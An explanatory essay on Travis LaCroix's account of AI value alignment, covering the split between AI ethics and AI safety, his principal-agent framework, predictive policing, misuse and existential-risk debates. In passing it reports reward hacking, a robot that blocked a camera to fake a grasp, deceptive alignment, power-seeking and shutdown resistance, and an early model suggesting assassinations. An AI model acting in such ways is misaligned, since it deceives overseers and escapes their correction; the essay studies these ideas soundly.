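# Travis LaCroix on present-day AI harms and long-term alignment risk

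## What does LaCroix say about the division between AI ethics and AI safety?

Travis LaCroix is a philosopher at Durham University, in England, who works on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). His book *Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem* (2025) is about alignment, which researchers usually define as the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with human values or intentions. LaCroix starts from systems already in use, whereas many discussions of alignment start from superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds human ability in practically all domains, and what it might do if it pursued the wrong goals. He considers a policing program misaligned if it keeps sending officers back to neighbourhoods they have always over-policed, and he thinks a system can be misaligned simply because nobody can check what it does.

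This puts him in an odd position between the AI ethics and AI safety research communities, which use much of the same vocabulary but have little else in common.

### The two fields

Researchers in AI ethics mostly study the harm that deployed systems do to people now. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) trace the field to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. Its usual topics are fairness (bias in data and models), accountability (who is responsible for a harm) and transparency (whether people can understand decisions made about them).

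AI safety, on their account, began with philosophers who worried about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gave the field an engineering agenda. The paper's problems include reward hacking and scalable oversight, which can both arise without a superintelligence. Reward hacking occurs when a system scores well on its measure of success without doing the job. Scalable oversight is the difficulty of supervising a system when checking its work takes a lot of time or money.

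When an AI system fails, safety researchers tend to look for a badly specified objective. Ethics researchers tend to look at the institutions around the system and the old inequalities it reproduces, and to ask whose interests the objective served. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), people sometimes count alignment as a third community and sometimes as part of one of the other two.

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the division by sorting 6,442 papers, published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, into safety, ethics and mixed work, largely by keyword. They then mapped who had written with whom and found that 83.1 percent of collaborations were within one field. Individual researchers seem less divided than that figure suggests, since 51 percent of the authors with at least two papers in the set had work that matched both safety and ethics keywords.

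Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to score 3,555 AI ethics and AI safety papers on how much each engaged with the other field and how much it brought the two together. They classed 95.4 percent as disengaged. Only 32 papers fell into what they call radical confrontation, where one side tries to discredit the other. Open quarrels are easy to find on social media but rare in the research literature, where people mostly ignore the other field, even though the study found both groups working on transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

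What Roytburg and Miller call the Distraction Argument is roughly that money, talent and attention are finite, and that devoting them to improbable catastrophes takes them away from people, often in marginalised communities, whom existing systems already harm. It also holds that this postpones justice for those people until somebody has dealt with a speculative danger. Nyrup (2026), in *Travis LaCroix’s Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, a review of the book, points to an underlying disagreement over whether superintelligence is even a remotely plausible threat. The two complaints are separate, since one could grant that catastrophe is possible and still object to how resources are allocated. Safety researchers complain in turn that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are often too unspecific for an engineer to build anything from.

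### How alignment came to be about superintelligence

Burden and colleagues (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, describe the alignment problem as a refinement of a much older fear, found in *Frankenstein*, that human creations will turn on their makers. They write that this speculation became more rigorous in the 2000s, when researchers began to model AI systems as rational agents that maximise expected value and asked what such an agent would do if allowed to act in the real world. Researchers identified many of the possible dangers this way.

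Around 2015 and 2016, "AI safety" could reasonably be taken to refer to either ordinary accidents or human extinction. Andrew Critch, a researcher concerned with extinction risk, recalled in a podcast that after the phrase became respectable in those years, people who shared his concern used it as a euphemism for preventing human extinction. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020) reproduces the passage.

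LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, briefly recounts the same history. He notes that some writers define alignment as the task of controlling systems more capable than their designers. He also cites Peter Eckersley's observation that most worries about aligning future systems rest on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. LaCroix says these debates clarified important concepts, but that their legacy "can sometimes obscure the fact that problems of misalignment already arise" in present systems.

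LaCroix's criticism of alignment researchers is fairly mild. He credits them with practical work on deployed systems, including training on human feedback and methods for inspecting what goes on inside a model, and does not accuse them of neglecting such systems. He finds the politics under-theorised: how competing groups set a system's objectives, who decides what standard it must meet, and who is answerable afterwards.

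### Whose values?

LaCroix came to AI ethics and safety from the study of communication. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he completed his doctorate in 2020 in a department of logic and philosophy of science at the University of California, Irvine, with a dissertation on complex signals. Much of his early work uses signalling games, mathematical models in which a sender knows something, a receiver has to act, and the two must arrive at a shared use of signals. From 2018 to 2021 he also did research at Mila, the Quebec AI institute, under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. He taught ethics and computer science at Dalhousie University in Canada from 2021 and moved to Durham in 2024. In his later work, LaCroix describes misalignment as a failure of coordination between parties who know different things, as someone with this training probably would.

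The book grew out of a Dalhousie course on computing and society. LaCroix told Durham University that he could not find a suitable textbook for the course because the existing material was either too advanced or scattered across journals. He wrote one, and also used it to argue for a new definition. Nyrup reports that LaCroix acknowledges a tension between these two aims in the preface, and that he ends by calling the book "the first word on the subject, rather than the last".

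LaCroix objects that the standard definition doesn't specify whose values count. He argues that "the values of humanity" is not a usable target under either of two readings. If "human values" means the specific preferences that all people share, the overlap shrinks with each person added, and because people want conflicting things, it is effectively empty for humanity as a whole. If it means something everyone could accept, such as justice or welfare, the values are too coarse for an engineer to work out what the system should optimise.

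A third option is to combine conflicting preferences by some rule, as voting does. LaCroix considers a version of this. He says current training methods tend to align models with average preferences, which smooths over legitimate differences between people, but he allows that better aggregation methods could preserve disagreement. So the argument does not rule out aligning a system with a large and divided public. It does establish that somebody has to choose the rule, and the standard definition gives no guidance on who that should be.

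Other philosophers had already split alignment into a technical part (how to encode values) and a normative part (which values to encode). LaCroix thinks this split helps less than it seems to, because calling a question normative does not answer it. He proposes asking when misalignment arises, and answers that it does when a person delegates a task to an AI system and either the system's objective is a poor stand-in for what the person wants or the person lacks information about the system.

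LaCroix's definition combines ideas from both fields. He applies safety researchers' diagnosis of a badly specified objective to the harms that ethics researchers study. He also asks everyone who works on alignment to consider whose interests the objective serves, as ethics researchers do.

The book's layout reflects these priorities. Part II is about how misalignment arises, with separate chapters covering bias and fairness, opacity, and the human costs of AI. AI safety gets one chapter in Part III, where it appears among approaches to alignment alongside machine ethics, the attempt to build moral decision-making into machines. LaCroix discusses superintelligence in an appendix, whose nine sections include existential risk, the control problem (how people could keep control of a system more capable than they are), and criticism.

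This arrangement separates topics that are often grouped together as "AI safety." The safety chapter covers the concrete problems of 2016 and adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model. All of these come up in ordinary machine learning. Extinction is in the appendix. LaCroix therefore draws the line between existing systems and hypothetical ones, which puts a good part of AI safety on the same side as AI ethics. Layout is weak evidence of an author's position, though, especially in a textbook, where the author has to consider what students need and what an instructor can skip.

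### Three claims that are easy to confuse

LaCroix's writings do not equally support three claims that a reader might take from them: that present harms are alignment problems, that catastrophic scenarios have the same structure as those harms, and that the division between AI ethics and AI safety is therefore unnecessary.

LaCroix explicitly states that present harms are alignment problems. In *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, LaCroix (2024) writes that instances of the problem are "truly ubiquitous", and he includes both machine bias and unfairness and the "accidents" of AI safety, such as reward hacking. He counts bias as misalignment "at least to the extent that we do not want or intend" models to act in racist or sexist ways. This condition depends on who "we" refers to. A biased system could do exactly what its owner wanted if the owner were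 a company that did not care about discrimination. To call that system misaligned, one has to count the interests of the people it discriminates against. LaCroix does count them, which is why the question of whose values matter is central for him.

LaCroix also considers value alignment urgent because of present conditions. Nyrup quotes him calling it "one of the most pressing issues in AI ethics" and stresses that LaCroix's reasons do not involve superintelligence. LaCroix put this more bluntly to Durham University, saying the problem is urgent "not because of hypothetical threats from superintelligent AI" but because a small number of very powerful actors develop and deploy AI systems.

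LaCroix has said less often and less directly that catastrophic scenarios share the structure of present harms. He comes close in the 2024 paper, where he responds to the worry that nobody could control a machine of human-level intelligence. He points out that people have always produced agents of human-level intelligence whom they only partly control, namely children, and that children's values can evidently be aligned. He adds that a superintelligence would presumably have very little common ground with people, so cooperating with it would require language. In both passages he applies his general account of alignment to the extreme case.

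The definition alone supports the same conclusion. If alignment problems can arise whenever a person delegates a task to an AI system under the conditions LaCroix describes, then they can arise when the system is superintelligent, since the definition sets no upper limit on capability. If such a system existed, its misalignment would belong to the same class, but it does not follow that such a system is likely or that anyone should plan for one. LaCroix glosses "hypothetical" as "fictional" three times in the 2024 paper when he writes about such systems.

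The claim that the division between the fields is unnecessary is an interpretation of LaCroix's account. It is a natural one, because his definition puts biased software and reward hacking in one class, which makes it seem arbitrary that different people study them at different conferences. LaCroix also says that his account complements existing technical work on alignment and does not replace it. He has presented it to both fields, publishing the 2026 paper at one of the two main AI ethics conferences and speaking to the Durham AI Safety Initiative in January of that year.

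Other evidence points the other way. Nyrup reads the book as an attempt to salvage the alignment problem from its association with superintelligence and connect it to the concerns of AI ethics. A safety researcher could reasonably see that as AI ethics taking over the concept. In the remark to Durham University about hypothetical threats, LaCroix also ranks the two sets of concerns much as the critics of AI safety do.

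Unlike LaCroix, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh address the division directly. Kasirzadeh, who organised a symposium on value alignment with LaCroix in 2023, joins Gyevnár in arguing for "critical bridging", in which the two fields look for shared problems and keep their real disagreements in view. They do not call for a merger, and they allow that bridging the communities may be neither feasible nor desirable, since separate groups can pursue lines of inquiry that a forced synthesis would dilute. LaCroix's definition could serve their purpose well, because it gives the two fields a common description of problems they now describe separately. But the Distraction Argument is largely about how to divide a budget between biased software and extinction, and a funder could not decide that from a common description.

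## How can one definition cover biased software and catastrophic risk?

LaCroix's definition can cover both biased software and catastrophic risk because it classifies failures by how they come about, regardless of how much damage they do. He takes this approach from economics, where a principal-agent problem is one that can arise when one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent).

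### The principal-agent problem

Suppose a homeowner hires a roofer. The homeowner wants a roof that lasts for decades, while the roofer wants to get paid and move on. The roofer also knows much more about roofs, and about this roof once work starts. Economists call this gap in knowledge an information asymmetry and distinguish three forms of it.

Adverse selection happens before the deal, when the homeowner can't tell a skilled roofer from a bad one. Moral hazard happens afterwards, when the roofer can skimp on the layers under the tiles because the homeowner can't see them. Non-verifiability can arise even when both know the work is poor, if the homeowner can't prove it to a court or can't do so at a reasonable cost.

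In the standard economic model, conflicting incentives are neither sufficient nor necessary for a principal-agent problem. They aren't sufficient because, if the homeowner could observe everything and prove it in court, she could write a contract that paid only for the right work, and the roofer's wish to finish early would make no difference. To show that they aren't necessary, LaCroix imagines a game in which the principal picks a number, the agent has to guess it, and both receive a payoff only if the guess is right. Their interests are identical, but the agent will usually fail because the agent doesn't know the number. LaCroix concedes that the result about contracts holds in an idealised model and that one might doubt whether it applies to real dealings between people.

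### Two conditions and three axes

In LaCroix's version, the principal is one or more humans and the agent is an AI system. A value alignment problem can arise if the system's objective function (the mathematical formula it is trained to maximise or minimise) differs from what the principal really wants, or if there is an information asymmetry between the principal and the system. As Nyrup observes, this account identifies a class of problems by the circumstances that produce them and doesn't directly define misalignment itself.

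LaCroix has changed his mind about how the two conditions relate. In the 2024 paper, he argued that because missing information generates principal-agent problems in economics, alignment must also be mainly a problem of missing information. The condition about objectives therefore mattered little. He drops this inference in the 2026 paper. A roofer has motives that a good contract can redirect, whereas an AI system, on his account, has only the objective that people have given it. Since nobody can write that objective completely and correctly, he now thinks a bad objective can cause misalignment even when no information is missing.

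LaCroix derives three axes from the definition, and a system can be more or less aligned along each. The objectives axis is about how well the system's formal goal captures what the principal wants. The information axis is about how far people can observe, understand and check the system. The principals axis is about whose interests the system serves when people's interests differ.

The definition has no separate condition for the principals axis. *Deep Learning and Ethics*, an earlier textbook chapter by LaCroix and Prince (2023), sets out only the two conditions, with bias as an example of a bad objective and lack of explainability as an example of missing information. LaCroix adds the axis because a system nearly always has more than one principal. He divides principals into shareholders, who build, deploy, regulate, use or profit from a system, and stakeholders, whom the system affects.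 The two groups overlap, but he expects misalignment to be most serious where someone belongs to only one of them.

He calls the axes "orthogonal but interacting". They are orthogonal, in his sense, because each can go wrong alone and progress on one doesn't guarantee progress on another. People may specify an objective perfectly and still have no way to check the outputs. An accurate system that anyone can inspect may still serve one group at another's expense. The axes interact because, in practice, a change on one often disturbs the others. A more faithful objective may require more data and a more complicated model, which fewer people can understand. Involving more of the people affected makes the objective harder to define.

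### Predictive policing

LaCroix's main worked example is software that forecasts where crime will happen so that a police force can decide where to send its officers.

On the objectives axis, the charitable reading is that the police force wants less crime. The software predicts where crime is most likely, which is a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for that goal. Nobody can observe future crime, so the developers train the software on past arrests, which are a proxy for the proxy. Arrests are a better record of where the police have been than of where crimes have occurred.

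This creates a feedback loop. Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime, but one has had twice as many patrols and therefore twice as many arrests. If the software divides patrols in proportion to past arrests, the first neighbourhood will get two thirds of the officers, who will make two thirds of all the arrests. The new data will keep matching the forecast, and nobody could learn from them that the two places have the same amount of crime. If the software instead sends every spare patrol to whichever place has more arrests, the gap in arrests will widen. LaCroix quotes the sociologist Ruha Benjamin, who calls such a system a "crime production algorithm".

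The information axis concerns who could notice this. Developers, police and residents each know different things about the data and the model, and the residents of the over-policed neighbourhood have the least access to either. They may know that the arrest figures reflect where police patrol, but they are in the worst position to get the model corrected.

On the principals axis, the police force delegates the task and the residents bear much of the harm. A force that wanted more arrests, or wanted to justify its existing patrols, might be satisfied with the software, which would then be well aligned for the force but badly misaligned for the neighbourhood. *Fighting Pre-Crime?* (2026), a law journal article that calls for more transparency in police use of AI, recounts a Florida case in which police hounded a minor who had committed no serious offence, because an algorithm using school records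 and other data had marked him as a likely offender. That program made forecasts about people, not places, so the loop described above may not apply to it, but there too one party chose the system and another was harmed by it.

LaCroix puts the biased arrest data on the objectives axis in one passage and on the information axis in another. He also says that the axes, though separable in analysis, are hard to separate in practice. So it seems best to treat them as three questions to ask about any failure, since a failure may involve more than one axis.

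### Where the safety problems fit

In the book, LaCroix puts bias and fairness under objectives, transparency under information, and privacy, sustainability and accountability under principals. In the 2026 paper, LaCroix does the same for the technical problems that safety researchers study.

Reward hacking falls under objectives because it depends on the score being a poor proxy for the job. So does outer alignment, the problem of making the objective function match what people want. LaCroix and Prince give the example of a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces. It may learn to capture many pieces but draw many games, when its developers wanted it to win.

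Inner alignment, the problem of making a system behave as intended even when its objective function is right, falls under the information axis. The system may learn something other than what its developers intended because training can settle on a solution that is only better than its near neighbours, or because the training data may be unrepresentative. The fit with the axis is a little loose, since the failure is in the learning and the missing information mostly explains why nobody catches it.

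LaCroix matches several other safety problems to the economists' asymmetries:

- Scalable oversight is a case of non-verifiability, because checking the work costs too much.
- Safe exploration, the problem of letting a system learn by trial and error without doing something dangerous on the way, is a case of moral hazard.
- The opacity of large neural networks resembles adverse selection, because people take on an agent whose abilities and inner workings they can't assess beforehand.

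Robustness, which means continuing to behave well when conditions differ from those in training, also belongs on the information axis. A model may do well on everything its developers test and then act unpredictably in a situation they didn't foresee.

A robot described in *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) shows how objectives and information combine. Its developers were training it to grasp objects, with human evaluators judging its success through a camera. It learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The evaluators' approval was a poor proxy for grasping, and they couldn't see enough to know that. The paper cites the robot when discussing deceptive alignment, a much more alarming possibility in which a capable system with the wrong goals behaves well in training so that its developers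 will deploy it. In LaCroix's terms, this would again be a bad objective hidden by an information asymmetry, but the system would be exploiting the asymmetry on purpose, and the consequences could be catastrophic.

LaCroix accepts that his framework extends this far. On his research page, he lists "control problems" with bias and opacity among the things one can restate in terms of value alignment. This is more direct than anything in the 2024 or 2026 papers, but it is a single phrase in a summary of his work, and he doesn't explain there how he would restate them.

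### Is misuse a kind of misalignment?

None of the safety problems LaCroix maps in the 2026 paper belongs on the principals axis. Deliberate misuse, where someone uses an AI system to do harm and it follows their instructions, would be an obvious candidate.

In the 2023 chapter, LaCroix and Prince treat misuse separately from problems caused by poor objectives and missing information, since people can misuse a system that functions correctly. Their examples include authoritarian states that use face recognition to identify and silence protesters, and criminals who use language models to write convincing phishing emails. They add that openness can make a system easier for bad-faith actors to exploit, because everyone can inspect it. Later in the chapter they distinguish misuse from misalignment less clearly, writing that a system's objectives can diverge from human values either unintentionally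 or through misuse. LaCroix draws the distinction more firmly on his research page, which lists publications up to 2025. He writes there that every problem in machine ethics reduces to value alignment "outside of the intentional misuse of AI systems by bad-faith actors".

The principals axis makes that exception hard to defend. LaCroix counts end users as shareholders, so a fraudster using a chatbot is a shareholder and the person who loses money is a stakeholder. He also holds that a system can be well aligned for one principal and misaligned for another, giving the example of an algorithm that optimises a company's profit at the expense of public welfare. Replacing the company with the fraudster leaves the structure unchanged. The fraudster acts in bad faith and the company may not, but the definition does not depend on the principal's intentions.

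LaCroix doesn't extend his framework to deliberate misuse himself. The 2026 paper doesn't discuss it, and the research page excludes it. Someone else could use his axes to extend the framework to an AI-assisted terrorist attack, but he may have good reason not to. If every victim of a system counts as one of its principals, almost any harmful use of AI becomes misalignment, including cases where no change to the system would help and the sensible response is to arrest the person who misused it.

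Guest and colleagues approach the same cases with a narrower definition, in which alignment is the extent to which a system acts as its developer intended. This lets them say that alignment itself is sometimes harmful, which they call the bad principal problem. If the party a system is aligned with wants to misuse it, better alignment makes the system more useful to that party and less likely to cause an accident that might have deterred the misuse. They give the example of a totalitarian government that uses well-aligned systems for mass surveillance.

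The problem arises only when the person misusing the system is also its principal. If a chatbot's user asks for help with a bioweapon and its developer has forbidden such help, better alignment with the developer makes a refusal more likely. Guest and colleagues mention an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not yet to be harmless. When a tester posed as an anti-AI radical, it suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. That version, which OpenAI never meant to release, was dangerous because it was, in one sense, very well aligned with its user.

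LaCroix has little reason to disagree with Guest and colleagues about the facts of such cases. But Guest and colleagues can say that a system has become more aligned and that this is bad news, whereas for LaCroix the statement is incomplete unless it specifies for whom. His version has the advantage of keeping the surveillance state's victims in view, while theirs makes it easier to ask whether a particular piece of alignment research will do more harm than good.

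Researchers who worry about catastrophe still debate that question. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that misaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI agents with general abilities, would pose catastrophic risks, and that aligned AGI would create a substantial risk of people misusing it catastrophically. They think alignment methods could in principle avoid this trade-off, but that many current techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely. The remedies they suggest include good governance as well as technical measures. Guest and colleagues likewise recommend licences for developers of powerful systems, limits on access to large computing clusters, and better security for model weights, the learned numbers someone would need to copy a model and realign it to themselves. These measures affect who gets to be a principal, and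 a better objective function wouldn't replace them.

### Why LaCroix thinks alignment gets harder

In machine learning, the "scaling hypothesis" is the idea that performance improves with bigger models, more data and more computing power. LaCroix proposes a counterpart for alignment, arguing that a system becomes harder to align as it becomes more general, as people use it in more settings, and as those it affects become more diverse.

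Each kind of growth adds its own difficulty. A more general system has to behave well in more situations, many of them unlike its training. Wider use brings it under laws and customs that its developers may not have considered. A more diverse group of people is more likely to include some who want incompatible things. The models also become harder to interpret and audit, and the expertise and computing power needed to study them become concentrated in a few institutions. LaCroix therefore has a reason to expect trouble from more capable systems without relying on instrumental convergence or any assumption about what a superintelligence would want.

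LaCroix uses AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as a contrasting case. He attributes part of its success to its narrow target, an objective that scientists can state formally, and its small number of direct stakeholders. A chatbot that serves schoolchildren, doctors and journalists in many countries has none of these features.

Comparing AlphaFold with a chatbot can't settle much, because they differ in several ways at once. Scientists can check AlphaFold's predictions against protein structures determined in the laboratory, and that may matter more than how few people the system affects. Predictive policing is also a narrow tool, but it is LaCroix's own leading example of misalignment, which suggests that conflict between the people involved can do more damage than generality does. LaCroix says the three kinds of growth tend to happen together. This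 is probably true of chatbots, but it makes the separate effects hard to distinguish.

The hypothesis is also difficult to test, for a reason LaCroix gives. Measuring how far an objective function falls short of the true aim requires a formal statement of that aim, and anyone who had one would use it as the objective. He concludes that for sufficiently complex aims, measuring the degree of misalignment is impossible in principle. If so, nobody can directly check whether misalignment has grown in the general-purpose systems that most concern him. He presents the hypothesis as a claim about how the axes interact, not as a theorem, and it is reasonable to accept it for now as a well-motivated expectation.

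LaCroix thinks it is a mistake to talk of "solving" alignment, because alignment comes in degrees and is always relative to somebody. He regards complete alignment with every principal as incoherent for a complex system that has many of them. A fix that works today may also stop working as the data, users and uses change. For example, each round of policing alters the data for the next. So he treats alignment as continuing governance and assigns institutions to each axis. Regulators, safety boards and liability law can restrict which objectives companies pursue. Audits, incident reports and independent evaluators can spread information beyond the developer. Public consultation and democratic oversight can change whose interests count.

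LaCroix considers a simpler proposal from the philosophers Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, who suggest that people with different values might still agree on a fair procedure for choosing a system's objectives. He thinks this would help on the principals axis. But a fair vote on what a policing program should do wouldn't make arrest records a better measure of crime or let residents see how the model works. He wants the people a system affects to be able to contest it both before and after deployment, and to have a say in whether it should exist.

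## Where does this place him among existential-risk writers and their critics?

LaCroix expects alignment to get harder as AI systems become more general and more people use them. Writers on existential risk expect something much worse, and their reasons have little to do with the number of users. They argue that a sufficiently capable system with the wrong goal would permanently take control away from people because control would help it reach that goal.

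### The argument for existential risk

Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, trace the worry about existential risk from AI to the novelist Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 that machines might one day hold supremacy over the world, and to Alan Turing, who warned in 1951 that intelligent machines would eventually "take control". Nyrup points to two books for its modern form, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

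Bostrom begins by separating capability from good goals. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at finding ways to reach a goal, and a system could have that skill whatever its goal was. His best-known illustration is an AI that tries to make as many paperclips as possible and has no reason to stop when people would want it to.

The next step is instrumental convergence. A paperclip maker can produce more paperclips if it has money, energy and computing power, and if nobody switches it off or changes its goal. The same holds for a system whose goal is to prove theorems or cure cancer. One can therefore predict, without knowing a very capable system's goal, that it would seek resources and resist being switched off or having its goal changed. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, call this the Problem of Power-Seeking. They stress that it depends on certain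 assumptions, and they examine separately whether AI systems would seek power, whether they could get it, and whether catastrophe would follow.

Finally, the failure could not be undone. Engineers usually learn from things that break, but they would get no second attempt once a superintelligence had secured its own position. In Roytburg and Miller's summary, Bostrom concludes that alignment research must come before the technology because the possible outcomes are so extreme, while Yudkowsky thinks any superintelligence derived from current methods would be uncontrollable and would lead to human extinction.

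### What LaCroix accepts and what he leaves aside

LaCroix agrees with Bostrom that a misspecified objective is dangerous, and for much the same reason. In the 2026 paper on the three axes, LaCroix writes that a model cannot distinguish a proxy from the task it stands in for, so the proxy is the model's objective. The paperclip maker is an extreme case.

LaCroix doesn't use instrumental convergence. He writes that misalignment comes from gaps in the proxy and not from "the agent's will". Bostrom could accept this, because the argument for existential risk requires a system that chooses actions by their consequences and looks far enough ahead for power to be useful, but it doesn't require a will. Whether training produces such systems is an empirical question that a definition of the alignment problem can't settle.

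The claim that failure could be permanent is harder to reconcile with LaCroix's proposal to treat alignment as continuing governance, because the proposal assumes that people will still be able to make corrections after a serious mistake. The proposal is sensible for software used by police, which does its damage over years while somebody could still switch it off.

LaCroix has a concept that could accommodate the extreme case: "inductive risk", philosophers of science's term for the idea that how much evidence one should demand depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. He argues that where nobody can measure misalignment, decisions about deployment must rest on the balance of potential harms and benefits under uncertainty. An existential-risk writer would agree and add extinction to the list of harms, a step LaCroix doesn't take in the paper.

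Bengio, who supervised LaCroix at Mila, holds the opposing view and has since become one of the most prominent scientists to warn of catastrophe from AI. LaCroix lists a joint manuscript with him on optimisation, rules and norms that they were presenting by November 2019. In the 2026 paper, LaCroix cites two of Bengio's warnings, *How Rogue AIs May Arise* (2023) and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), in a footnote on alignment as a problem about systems more capable than their designers, but he doesn't argue with them there.

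LaCroix and Bengio seem to differ most over agency. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. They treat agency as a real and dangerous property that engineers could leave out. LaCroix suspects that much of what people call agency in AI is a matter of labelling.

### "Alignment" as a loaded word

LaCroix wrote *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) with Fintan Mallory, a philosopher at Durham, and Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face. They introduce the term "glosslighting" for using a technical word to evoke its everyday meaning while remaining able to deny that meaning. For example, "hallucination" suggests a mind that misperceives things, but a developer challenged on this can reply that the word only refers to a kind of statistical error. This counts as glosslighting even if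 the speaker doesn't intend to mislead anyone, provided the misunderstanding is foreseeable and institutions reward the use of the word.

One of their examples is "agent". They describe an "agentic" system as a loop that generates text, calls software tools, stores the results and repeats until it meets a stopping condition, and they say its apparent initiative comes from repeated calls to a model, not from autonomy. They also mention "goal-directed behaviour" and "scheming", words people often use to make the existential-risk argument.

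"Alignment" is another of their examples. The word suggests moral harmony between machines and people to the public and policymakers, but in a laboratory it usually means doing well on some narrow proxy, such as a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. LaCroix and his co-authors think this gap lets developers hint at ethical assurance while promising very little. They point out that programmers once called unintended behaviour a bug. Their appendix, a translation guide for researchers who talk to journalists and officials, offers "a software bug or design defect" as a simpler description of alignment, though they must mean misalignment.

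This is slightly awkward for LaCroix, who put "value alignment" in a book title and gave it his own technical definition. But LaCroix and colleagues accept that sciences often start with everyday words and make them more exact. They object to exploiting both meanings at once. LaCroix states his definition openly, and his habit of asking "aligned for whom?" makes it harder for readers to assume the reassuring everyday meaning. A charge of glosslighting would be hard to support on that evidence, although another word might have caused less confusion.

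A footnote in the paper gives a better idea of where he stands on existential risk. The main text says that experts keep repeating anthropomorphic descriptions of AI even though they understand the limits of those descriptions, and the footnote adds that it is sometimes unclear whether researchers believe them. Its examples are researchers who came to think their company's systems were becoming sentient, leading figures who suggest that predicting the next word may be enough for AGI, and the idea that these systems could threaten humanity's existence. For the last, it cites a 2025 Anthropic report on whether language models could become "insider threats", a much narrower subject than extinction.

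LaCroix and his co-authors are no more sympathetic in the main text. They describe superintelligence scenarios as thought experiments built on a common science-fiction theme, and say that misleading vocabulary feeds both hype and panic. In either case, they write, the aim is to generate hype "for the accumulation of capital".

None of this refutes the existential-risk argument, which one can restate in the literal language critics recommend. A program that selects outputs by their predicted effect on a score will tend to favour outputs that preserve its ability to raise the score. This claim does not attribute a mind to the program. Loose vocabulary can still hide whether a particular trained model is such a program. Critics are right to ask for evidence that it is, and the behaviour of AI agents in 2026 may supply it.

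After the footnote, it is difficult to regard LaCroix as a neutral go-between. In his book's history of AI, he titles the three waves of research "False Promises", "Empty Threats" and "Deep Hype". Roytburg and Miller cite Luccioni's 2023 TED talk, *AI is dangerous, but not for the reasons you think*, as a sign of how explicit the division has become. A paper with three authors is imperfect evidence of any one author's beliefs, but its tone matches LaCroix's own remarks about "fictional" systems.

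In *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022), a draft of the 2024 paper, LaCroix also says he will discuss how value alignment relates to the control problem for superintelligence. He seems best described as a critic of existential-risk writing who has kept the word "alignment" and the diagnosis of bad objectives that came with it.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

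LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni conclude that speculative narratives, whether utopian or catastrophic, "crowd out careful assessment". This is close to the Distraction Argument, which became prominent after the release of ChatGPT. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and called such talk unconstructive fearmongering. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued in *Scientific American* that focusing on speculative dangers draws attention away from demonstrated harms and suits technology companies. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related argument from Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

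A former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk replied to *Nature*'s editorial in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). He asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them, and accuses the critics of overlooking how risk management works. As his title suggests, a sufficiently terrible outcome deserves attention even at a low probability. This is a fair answer to someone who dismisses existential risk altogether, but less help to someone who takes both risks seriously and has to divide one budget between them.

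*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the objection into steps and finds the causal ones doubtful. ChatGPT may have increased investment, which then made people worry about existential risk. This is at least as plausible as the critics' claim that talk of existential risk increased hype and investment. Even if the talk did attract money, the money wouldn't necessarily distract anyone from present harms. The paper grants that technology executives who resist regulation and advocate self-regulation could well be a distraction, but it questions whether talk of existential risk made them prominent.

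In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested a version of the objection in three preregistered online survey experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Participants saw five headlines with opening text about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

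Participants who read about existential risk became more inclined to think AI could cause it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not become consistently less concerned about immediate harms. In the first study, they also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing those harms, by 0.18 points, though this effect was weaker in the third.

One result did suggest distraction. In the second study, the existential-risk headlines lowered ratings of how significant immediate harms would be by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After adjustment, this effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). The third study, which found no such effect, had more participants but none from Britain, so it was not an exact replication.

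In all groups of the third study, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing them. They rated the impact of the two as roughly equal if they happened. This is strange if they took the catastrophic scenarios literally, and it suggests that the ratings reflect a general level of worry better than a considered comparison.

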